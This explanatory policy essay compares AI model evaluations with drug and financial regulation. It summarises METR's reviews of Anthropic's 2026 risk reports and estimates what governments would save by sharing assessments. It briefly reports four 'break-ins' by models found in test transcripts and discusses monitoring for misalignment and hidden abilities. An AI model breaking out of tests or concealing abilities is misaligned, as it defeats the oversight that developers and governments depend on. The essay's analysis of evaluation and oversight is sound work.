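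Some AI tests only loosely resemble real use. METR has estimated the length of tasks that models can complete, mostly using tidy software problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model then available had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half of those tasks, which are closest to real work. Models have since become much more capable, but the result still shows that scores on tidy tasks can overstate what a model would do in a real office or attack.

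Testers can also overlook a danger because it has no precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether large mortgage companies could survive bad economic conditions, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the scenarios did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators often act without good outcome data too. In some areas of medicine, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on indirect signs, such as whether a tumor shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Companies often promise follow-up studies, but five years after the drug approvals of 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they made for those drugs.

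A test of whether a model can answer questions about dangerous viruses is a similar indirect sign. Drug regulators can eventually check whether tumor shrinkage predicts longer survival, but AI evaluators would need data from an actual attack to make the equivalent comparison. Human uplift studies that use harmless versions of the task are probably the nearest substitute.

Minor incidents provide some real data if somebody notices them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth while gathering material for METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Only the developer could have run these searches, so governments that want such data will need to require developers to report incidents or get direct access to the records.

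### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its models relied only partly on test results. The report's section on misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Tests provide evidence for some of the claims, while others depend on experience with earlier models or on how well Anthropic monitors its models' activity inside the company. Several are openly judgments, such as that a certain kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

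Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

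METR described this review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not redact anything. A foreign government that received only the word "low" would miss the most important information, which is whether that conclusion was based on limited abilities or strong safeguards. A conclusion based on limited abilities may not hold for the next model, whereas one based on strong safeguards could last longer.

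METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. The extra access made METR less dependent on the company's account but did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

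Drug regulators also disagree about evidence, as they did over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but each agency could analyze the trials itself. In METR's reviews, much of the assessment was interpretation, and some of the evidence behind it was secret. A government that accepted the test scores from such a review could still have most of the assessment left to do.

### What shared results would save

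Nobody has published an estimate for AI like the OECD's figure of €309 million a year in savings for chemicals, but a rough calculation is possible. If five developers each release four models a year that warrant a full assessment, there are 20 models to assess. If governments that would each have tested all 20 instead accept a single assessment of each model, they avoid 20 repeat assessments a year for every government beyond the first.

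| Governments that test | Repeats avoided a year | If only half of each assessment can be shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 180 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 | 190 |

The last column is more realistic, because each government would still want to test some things itself, such as its own languages or the security of its systems. Three governments is close to today's situation, and twenty is roughly the number that called for mandatory testing in September 2026.

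The financial savings would probably be modest. If an assessment takes ten people a month and costs €150,000 in total, avoiding the equivalent of 190 repeats a year would save about €29 million, less than a tenth of the OECD's figure for chemicals. To match that figure, each assessment would have to cost about €1.6 million. Computing could raise the cost considerably, especially for long cyberattack tests.

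Access to the model is much scarcer than money. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If 20 governments took turns of one week each, they would need 20 weeks, while a developer with four releases a year would have a new model after 13. The governments could test at the same time, since a developer can run many copies of a model. But the developer's staff would have to arrange secure access for 20 teams and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough experienced people for this.

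Deeper access is even harder to extend to many governments. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and desks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). If 20 governments each sent a team of that size, one company would have to host 120 outsiders, and developers worried about leaks are unlikely to agree to that.

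Skilled evaluators are also in short supply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in government agencies, which supports the point about staff.

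One team can serve many governments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If governments pooled their requests, they could ask for a month of deep access for one strong team instead of a few days for each of twenty teams. They would then all depend on that team's competence and independence, and its mistakes would affect every country that relied on its results.
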